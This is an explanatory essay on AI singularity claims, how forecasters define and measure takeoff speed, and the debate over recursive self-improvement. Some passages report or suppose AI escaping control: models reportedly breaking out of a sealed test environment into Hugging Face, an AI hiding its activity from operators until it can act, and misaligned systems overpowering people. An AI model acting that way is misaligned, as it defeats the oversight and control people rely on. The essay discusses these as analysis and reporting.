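# AI singularity and world-design claims, and how forecasters tell them from gradual progress

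## Singularity, intelligence explosion and world design: what is being claimed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point past which machine intelligence makes the future unlike anything before it. In most accounts, it follows an intelligence explosion, which begins when AI systems carry out AI research and speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Some people add that a superintelligent system will then take charge of the world and deliberately arrange its main institutions and physical systems to fit a goal. World design is a short name for this idea, and "planetary architect" is a label for the AI that would do it. Few people who talk about AI use "singularity" in the narrower mathematical sense of a quantity that grows without limit before a finite date.

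In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Journalists explained the remark in different ways. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) sets the threshold at AI that surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes technology that can improve itself, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes a point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement. These conditions are separate, because a system could surpass people without improving itself, or improve itself slowly enough for people to keep up.

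Altman's own description of the singularity fits none of them very well. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'* reports that in the same interview he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point. A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he had written that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He seems to mean a gradual process that is already under way.

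### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The account is a one-sentence paraphrase by Ulam, and it refers to technology in general, with no mention of thinking machines.

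In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

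*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, rapid progress would produce only a glut of technology that society never properly absorbed. He described four routes to such intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Once any of them succeeded, he expected existing models of the future to fail. The comparison is with physics, where the usual equations stop making sense at a singularity, much as they do when one divides by zero, as the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future explains.

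Vinge also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. If he was wrong, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work behind it, and the intellectual runaway would never start.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it considerably. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and so profoundly that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In his account, machines redesign themselves, but people merge with them and are not left behind. The questions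 and answers on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* give the end of the 2020s as the date for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil stated explicitly that growth rates would stay finite, though high enough that history would appear to rupture.

### Three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people mixed such claims together, and he sorted the claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

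Kurzweil's accelerating change school holds that technology feeds on itself, so future change will be faster than recent change. In its strong form, it claims that progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date future inventions, including AI. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present. Its strong form claims that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart, just as predicting a chess program's moves requires playing as well as the program. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong form claims that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size,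 as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, to predict the world of 2099 contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that such a future can't be predicted. It also assumes a pace of progress that an intelligence explosion would break.

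The three schools are easily mixed, and Altman's 2025 essay uses a phrase from each. He placed humanity "past the event horizon", described AI-assisted research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and called progress "one smooth curve". A reader who wants to check the claim has to decide which school's version to check, because evidence of a smooth curve would support Kurzweil's picture but would count against Yudkowsky's if the curve stayed smooth after machines took over the research.

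### How AI research could feed on itself

A present-day AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model does well at the tasks its developers set. Building a better model takes people, algorithms, data, code and computing power, or compute. Researchers think of a change, such as a more efficient training method or a new set of practice problems, and engineers write the code for it. The team tests the change in experiments, often on smaller models, and puts what works into a full training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full run can take three months or more. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

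Automating AI research means handing these steps to AI systems, and this has begun. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI wrote a few percent of the code that the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. With people supervising only at a high level, AI completed 1% of all research and development work by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August. The 80% figure covers only writing code, which is one step among several. In August, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

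Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build their own. By this definition, the process can speed up, hold steady or gradually stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it "full" only when a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same in turn. At the end of November 2026 he said that this did not yet exist but could in the near future, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

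The case for acceleration starts with the size of the AI research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would come entirely from this workforce improving algorithms, data and code, while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It could move quickly because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Diminishing returns, scarce compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs all work against acceleration.

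Researchers often measure the progress of AI systems by their time horizon. A time horizon of eight hours means that a system succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. Chan and colleagues report that in AI research, the best systems have gone from tasks of a few seconds in 2023 to tasks that take experts hours or days.

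Superintelligence, at the far end of the scale, is a system far more capable than the best people at practically every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished minds that surpass ours only by being much faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from minds that are better in kind. He doubted that speed alone would go very far, since a dog's mind sped up to live through a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

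### Four questions

With these terms in hand, one can take a singularity claim apart into four questions:

1. How fast does AI capability grow?
2. How far does it go?
3. How quickly does the world change as a result?
4. Does anyone, or anything, design the outcome?

The main authors give quite different sets of answers.

| | Growth of capability | Height reached | Change in the world | Designer |
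|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An explosion, once a machine can design a better one | Far beyond any person | Machines take over all problems of science and technology | The machines' handling decides between utopia and extermination |
| Vinge | A runaway, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution | As far above us as we are above animals | Perhaps "in the blink of an eye" | None needed; people can at most set the initial conditions |
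| Kurzweil | Exponential, on predictable curves | Trillions of trillions of times unaided human intelligence by 2100 | Every institution, within decades | None; people merge with their technology |
| Altman | One smooth curve | Beyond human level, by an unknown margin | Gradual, large in hindsight | None; access should be wide, with no person, company or country dominant |

Suppose that a company automates all its research and makes five years of progress in four months. Its new system writes software and proves theorems better than any person. Drug trials still last as long as patients take to respond, factories still wait for parts, and regulators still hold hearings. Within a year, three rivals have systems just as good, and none of the four companies can impose a plan on the others. In this scenario, AI capability has exploded and reached a superhuman level, but the world changes at close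 to its old speed and nobody is designing it. Chan and colleagues write that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### The claims of 2026 and the replies

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the claim before Altman did. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon, a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). Weeks later he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity" in reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents described in Fortune (2026). Others use more careful language. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of standing in the "foothills" of the singularity, and Amodei prefers "the AI exponential". Electrek (2026) pointed out that Musk had predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly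 human-level AI across the board, by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. That record is a good reason to discount his timing, though it isn't evidence about the systems themselves.

Critics have mostly addressed different questions. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that current models do not improve themselves. Their example is a security test, days before Altman's interview, in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so they learned nothing from what they did. This is correct, but Good's argument requires only a machine that designs a better successor, and a machine with fixed weights can do that. Riemer and Peter make a stronger objection when they add that people still start every round of training and engineering. The philosopher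 Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, takes a position in between. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually, like a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

On November 20, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem in mathematics. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if both examples are right, neither settles the matter under Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. One proof does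 not show that, and driving is a poor test of intellect. Riemer and Peter would not rank people against machines at all, because they think the two do not belong on the same scale.

Marcus objects in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the executives never define "singularity". He tries several definitions and rejects each. He credited current systems with at most two of the ten feats in a bet he had made about human-level AI, though he made that count before the Riemann proof. He also notes that employers are rehiring people and that the promised age of abundance has not come. Those observations bear on how fast the world is changing, but they would be just as true in the early months of an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

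They do not count against Altman's gradual version either, which allows daily life to go on looking normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation has no visible break, each new capability can be taken as another sign that it has arrived. Bostrom's comparison with a black hole raises the same problem, since someone who falls in crosses the event horizon without noticing. Such a claim is very hard to refute from everyday observation, which cannot confirm it either. Measurements of the pace of AI research are better evidence.

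The evidence so far points to people as the designers. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the Hugging Face incident were pursuing a task set by people and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Models that set their own goals and sustained themselves would be a different matter. Laboratory heads Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang agree that people should keep authority over society's future, but EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that they differ on whether people could surrender it or lose the ability to exercise it. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have since warned, as Portfolio reports, that even an AI perfectly aligned with human aims could escape human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would rather not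 build superintelligence at all than give up humanity's control over its own future.

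## How takeoff speed is defined and measured

A takeoff is the period between two stated levels of AI capability or impact, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. To measure it, a forecaster has to choose a quantity to track and the levels at which the takeoff starts and ends. People who argue about whether takeoff will be "fast" have often made different choices.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) writes AI capability at time t as x(t), and the first time capability reaches level y as T(y). The takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence then lasts T(superintelligence) − T(human level). In the paper's reference scenario, human-level AI is 50% of the way from the starting point to the limit of what is achievable, and superintelligence is 80% of the way. Without self-improvement, AI takes 24 years to reach human level and 96 to reach superintelligence, so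 takeoff lasts 72 years. Defining superintelligence as a higher level of capability would lengthen this takeoff without any change in AI progress.

The thresholds used to measure takeoff vary a lot. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and finishing at least ten times sooner. A system as good as human experts at everything would fall between the two. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two tend to mean a mild version of it. They therefore start measuring takeoff earlier, which makes it look longer.

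### Speed and continuity

AI progress can be both smooth and very fast. If AI went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years at an even pace, it would gain about 2.2 percentage points a month, with no sudden jump. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimeter away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

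A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the best AI score on a test has risen by 5 points a year, and the next system, a year later, scores 55 points higher, the trend accounts for 5 of those points. The other 50 would have taken ten years at the old rate, so this is a ten-year discontinuity. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses doublings instead of points. If the quantity used to double every year, a system eight times better than the trend predicts is three doublings, or three years, ahead.

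This number doesn't measure how long a takeoff lasts, and a steep climb without a jump scores zero. The number also depends on the trend the forecaster fits. Someone who fits a straight line to exponential growth will eventually find a "jump" that disappears on a logarithmic scale.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses a broader definition of discontinuity that includes a sudden jump in the rate of improvement, even if capability itself doesn't jump. A single curve whose growth rate keeps rising is "continuous, but fast".

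Continuous progress in a technology doesn't guarantee continuous effects, a point Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disputed in their online debate about takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects AI that is slightly worse than the most powerful kind to have almost as large an impact, somewhat earlier. Yudkowsky replied that some part of any process is continuous. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first critical nuclear pile, they had one that was almost critical. But an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of it, and may then act, so a small gain in ability would produce a very large change in behavior.

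The phrase "slow takeoff" is also confusing. Christiano uses it for a world in which AI has large effects before superintelligence, and therefore sooner than in a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten graphs both cases, with the "slow" curve higher at every point because early AI systems have already been speeding up research. Yudkowsky rejects this graph because the two sides also disagree about when superintelligence becomes reachable. He would draw the slow curve starting shortly before the fast one peaks and reaching the top later. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving the length of a takeoff in years and stating its start and end points.

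### Measures of capability

The classic measure, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The bands reflect how people could respond. A legislature can act during a slow takeoff, whereas a fast one might be over before anyone outside the laboratory had heard of it. The bands leave gaps (a takeoff of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate), but the starting point is a bigger problem because AI abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system at the median human level to be superhuman at many tasks already. There may therefore be no clear moment to measure from.

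Bostrom's measure also leaves out everything before human-level AI, and Tom Davidson thinks the main disagreement is about that period. In his 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, he measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber making sense of what they see.

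Two words in this definition need care:

- **Readily** means that organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and ways of working, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority.
- **Automate** means that there is also enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task now. An AI that can do an accountant's work hasn't met this condition until the world has the chips to replace all the accountants.

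Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could take AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labor, so at 20% AI could add about a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year.

The result depends on which tasks one counts. Davidson's central guess is about three years for the whole economy but five for AI research and development, where he expects automation to begin earlier. The share of tasks automated is also hard to measure, partly because new tasks keep appearing. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson raises another problem, with the 20% starting point. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating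 everything. AI could likewise pass 20% with methods that can't take automation any further.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones that follow the automation of AI research:

1. An **Automated Coder** can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.
2. A **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so it can take over all of AI research.
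3. A **Superintelligent AI Researcher** is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the distance between that person and the median researcher.
4. A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. An **artificial superintelligence** is ahead of the best people by twice the distance between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

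These milestones are useful for following a feedback loop inside a company, but "twice the distance" requires a scale of skill on which distances can be compared. The group describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

Writers who use this list also measure takeoff between different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats takeoff as the time from the SAR to superintelligence and beyond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts earlier, at the Automated Coder, and stops earlier, at the Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It estimates that this period lasts 18 months if a company works at full speed, with half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. Takeoff lengths from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

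Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation in another Planned Obsolescence post. AI is *adequate* in a field when it can make some progress there without any people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the field up. She thinks AI may be close to adequacy in AI research and puts parity a couple of years after that. She warns that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the number of years in their forecast.

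### The world-output test

In a 2018 post, Christiano defined takeoff speed by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. World output now grows by around 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be far outside modern experience.

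The test compares one growth rate with the rate just before it, so the number of years a doubling takes hardly matters by itself. In work for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past output and found a "fast" case between 4000 and 3000 BC. Output doubled in those 1,000 years, and no earlier doubling had taken as little as 4,000 years.

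A reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* does some useful arithmetic on where the boundary lies. Suppose that AI simply substitutes for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and call AI output *a*, growing by a factor *g* each year. World output doubles within a year when

1 + *g*·*a* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling of world output starts when AI produces as much as all people together (*a* = 1). Over the preceding four years, AI output has grown from about 1% of human output to 100%. With a little ordinary growth added, world output has already doubled in that time, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. World output has not come close to doubling by then,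 so takeoff is fast.

The boundary is therefore near a tripling each year, at least in this simple model. In reality, people and AI often make each other's work more valuable, so AI adds to output earlier, which pushes the result toward a slow takeoff.

World output is a poor guide to capability if something keeps AI out of the economy. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. If he is right, the ordinary statistics would never record a doubling of either kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* remarks that the test would still work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever the AIs built afterward.

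### One trajectory, five measures

An invented example illustrates the differences. In year 0, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In year 3 it can automate all of them, and in year 4 it is superintelligent. Progress is smooth throughout.

That is enough for Bostrom's measure, Davidson's measure and the size of any discontinuity. The AI Futures Project's milestones require more dates, so suppose the Automated Coder arrives in year 1 and the SAR in year 2. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes later, halfway between years 3 and 4, because it has to match the best experts and not just ordinary professionals.

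Christiano's test requires an assumption about how quickly new AI abilities are adopted. If businesses put each one to work quickly, and world output grows by 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% over four years, output rises from 100 to 224. This completes a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling has begun. If businesses and regulators instead move slowly, and growth is 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, output reaches only 119 by year 4. If superintelligent systems then get past these obstacles and output doubles in the following year, the one-year doubling comes first.

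| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI, year 3 | Superintelligence, year 4 | 1 year: moderate |
| Christiano, quick adoption | No fixed start | Four-year doubling complete in year 4 | Slow |
| Christiano, late adoption | No fixed start | One-year doubling from year 4 to year 5 | Fast |
| Davidson | 20% of tasks, year 0 | 100% of tasks, year 3 | 3 years |
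| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder, year 1 | Superintelligence, year 4 | 3 years |
| Discontinuity | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 years: no jump |

The AI is the same in every row. METR's milestones would give a takeoff of two years, and *Agreements Have a Clock* would give two and a half. In the two Christiano rows, quicker adoption makes the takeoff slower because the economy is already growing rapidly before the most powerful systems arrive. If adoption took decades and growth never went above 10% a year, output would take at least seven years to double. Neither of the doublings in Christiano's test would occur, so the test could not classify the takeoff even though superintelligence existed.

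### What AI could do and what people use it for

Davidson separates *capabilities takeoff*, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from *impact takeoff*, which is how quickly its effects grow. His own measure tracks capabilities, because it counts the tasks AI could automate, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, divides the process further. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters products and workplaces, and only later measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

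The gaps between these stages can be long. US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganizing a factory. Davidson tentatively expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do them all, but about ten years for the share of tasks AI actually does to rise from 20% to more than 95%. He attributes the slower adoption to the usual delays with new technology, resistance from workers and organizations, and justified caution about handing decisions to machines.

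He also describes ways AI's impact could grow faster than its capability, so that smooth progress in capability would look like a jump from outside. A company might keep its best systems for its own research and release them only when that research stopped yielding worthwhile gains, so the public would see several years of progress at once. If AI systems did not share human aims, their impact could rise very suddenly when they realized that together they could overpower people.

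Cotra suggests a measure closer to what outsiders would notice. It counts how many years' worth of progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work, where a year's worth is the average pace of the last 20 years. On a typical fast view, little changes in these fields while AI improves itself for some months, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months or even days. On a slow view, AI also has to automate its physical supply chain, and the world becomes unrecognizable over several years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or keep its old pace, which would not count as a takeoff by this measure.

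## The argument that smarter machines build smarter machines, and the dispute over sudden jumps

The case for expecting a takeoff goes back to Good's inference that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good (1962) had earlier made a rough estimate of the costs. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good later guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes today's models.

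This argument makes two claims. The first is that if machines can keep designing better machines, there could be an intelligence explosion, fast or slow. The second is that the explosion could be sudden if an ordinary mind is also only a small step from an exceptional one. People often argue about both claims at once, but the evidence for each is different.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's paragraph into steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

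1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a claim about such a slow change hardly matters, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to the same level of intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered 26 commentators in a second paper, *The Singularity*. He replied to Hanson that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries, which is well short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

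To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did, so our own case doesn't show that it evolves easily. Other critics, such as the philosopher John Searle, say that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, since superintelligent behavior would transform the world whether or not the machine understood anything.

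Much of this debate is now out of date. In 2010 Chalmers said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Companies have since used machine learning, one of the routes he listed, to build systems that outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, though not all.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. AI now beats the best people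 at chess and at a growing number of problems in mathematics. This makes the premise hard to reject, because a critic would have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at or near the highest level people can build.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose each AI system can build a successor 1.1 times as capable as itself. After *n* generations, capability is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level. It passes 100 times that level in generation 49, because ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3.

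The argument requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of diminishing returns, where the thesis fails, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these gains (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ...) gives a limit of about 1.21, so the machine could go on improving itself forever and never get more than about 21% better than its starting point.

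The thesis doesn't include how long a generation takes. 49 generations take less than a year at one week each, but just over 12 years at three months each. To argue that progress will be fast, Chalmers separately assumes that systems beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It requires some capacity, such as programming ability, that improves the ability to create systems with more of the same capacity, but this need not be a single quantity called intelligence. Abilities that people care about, such as doing science, must then improve along with it. Chalmers treats the strength of this correlation as an open question, though he finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

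A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. Imagine a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. A superteacher could then train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because brains have limits. An AI developer can add computing power or change the design, which a teacher can't do with a pupil's brain. But the parody still shows that the form of Good's argument doesn't establish an explosion unless each improvement keeps producing a large enough improvement in the next generation.

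### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He therefore leaves Chalmers's first two premises largely unchallenged and focuses on growth over many generations, which he gives five reasons to doubt.

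He starts with the burden of proof. An increase in intelligence by several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, so he thinks people who predict one need correspondingly strong evidence that it will happen, beyond showing that it is possible.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy ones are caught first, leaving even a better angler with only the difficult ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. This is a serious problem for the proportionality thesis, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. Each improvement can be harder than the last and still come sooner if the AI research workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, which has to be measured.

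Thorstad's third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Better chips also require mines, factories and energy. As for physical limits, transistors are already close to the size of atoms. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit, but sees little reason to think human brains are near it. Bottlenecks could make an intelligence explosion much slower without preventing it.

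The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

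This objection is weaker than it looks because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the ratio. Chalmers acknowledges the same problem on his own side, since an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad also challenged believers to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a system can do, is now a good candidate, but a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI.

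Thorstad is most persuasive on Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers argued that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have done his work, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything.

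Today's AI systems write code and run experiments for their successors, so the claim that more capable systems are more useful as designers is easier to defend than it was in 2010, though the problem of generalizing from one point remains.

### What believers can give up

Several replies to Thorstad defend a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, though they also think evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. Similarly, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

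Chalmers also argues that even if AI designs stop improving near the human level, developers can run them faster and make more copies. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being could do far more than we can, whether or not we call it more intelligent.

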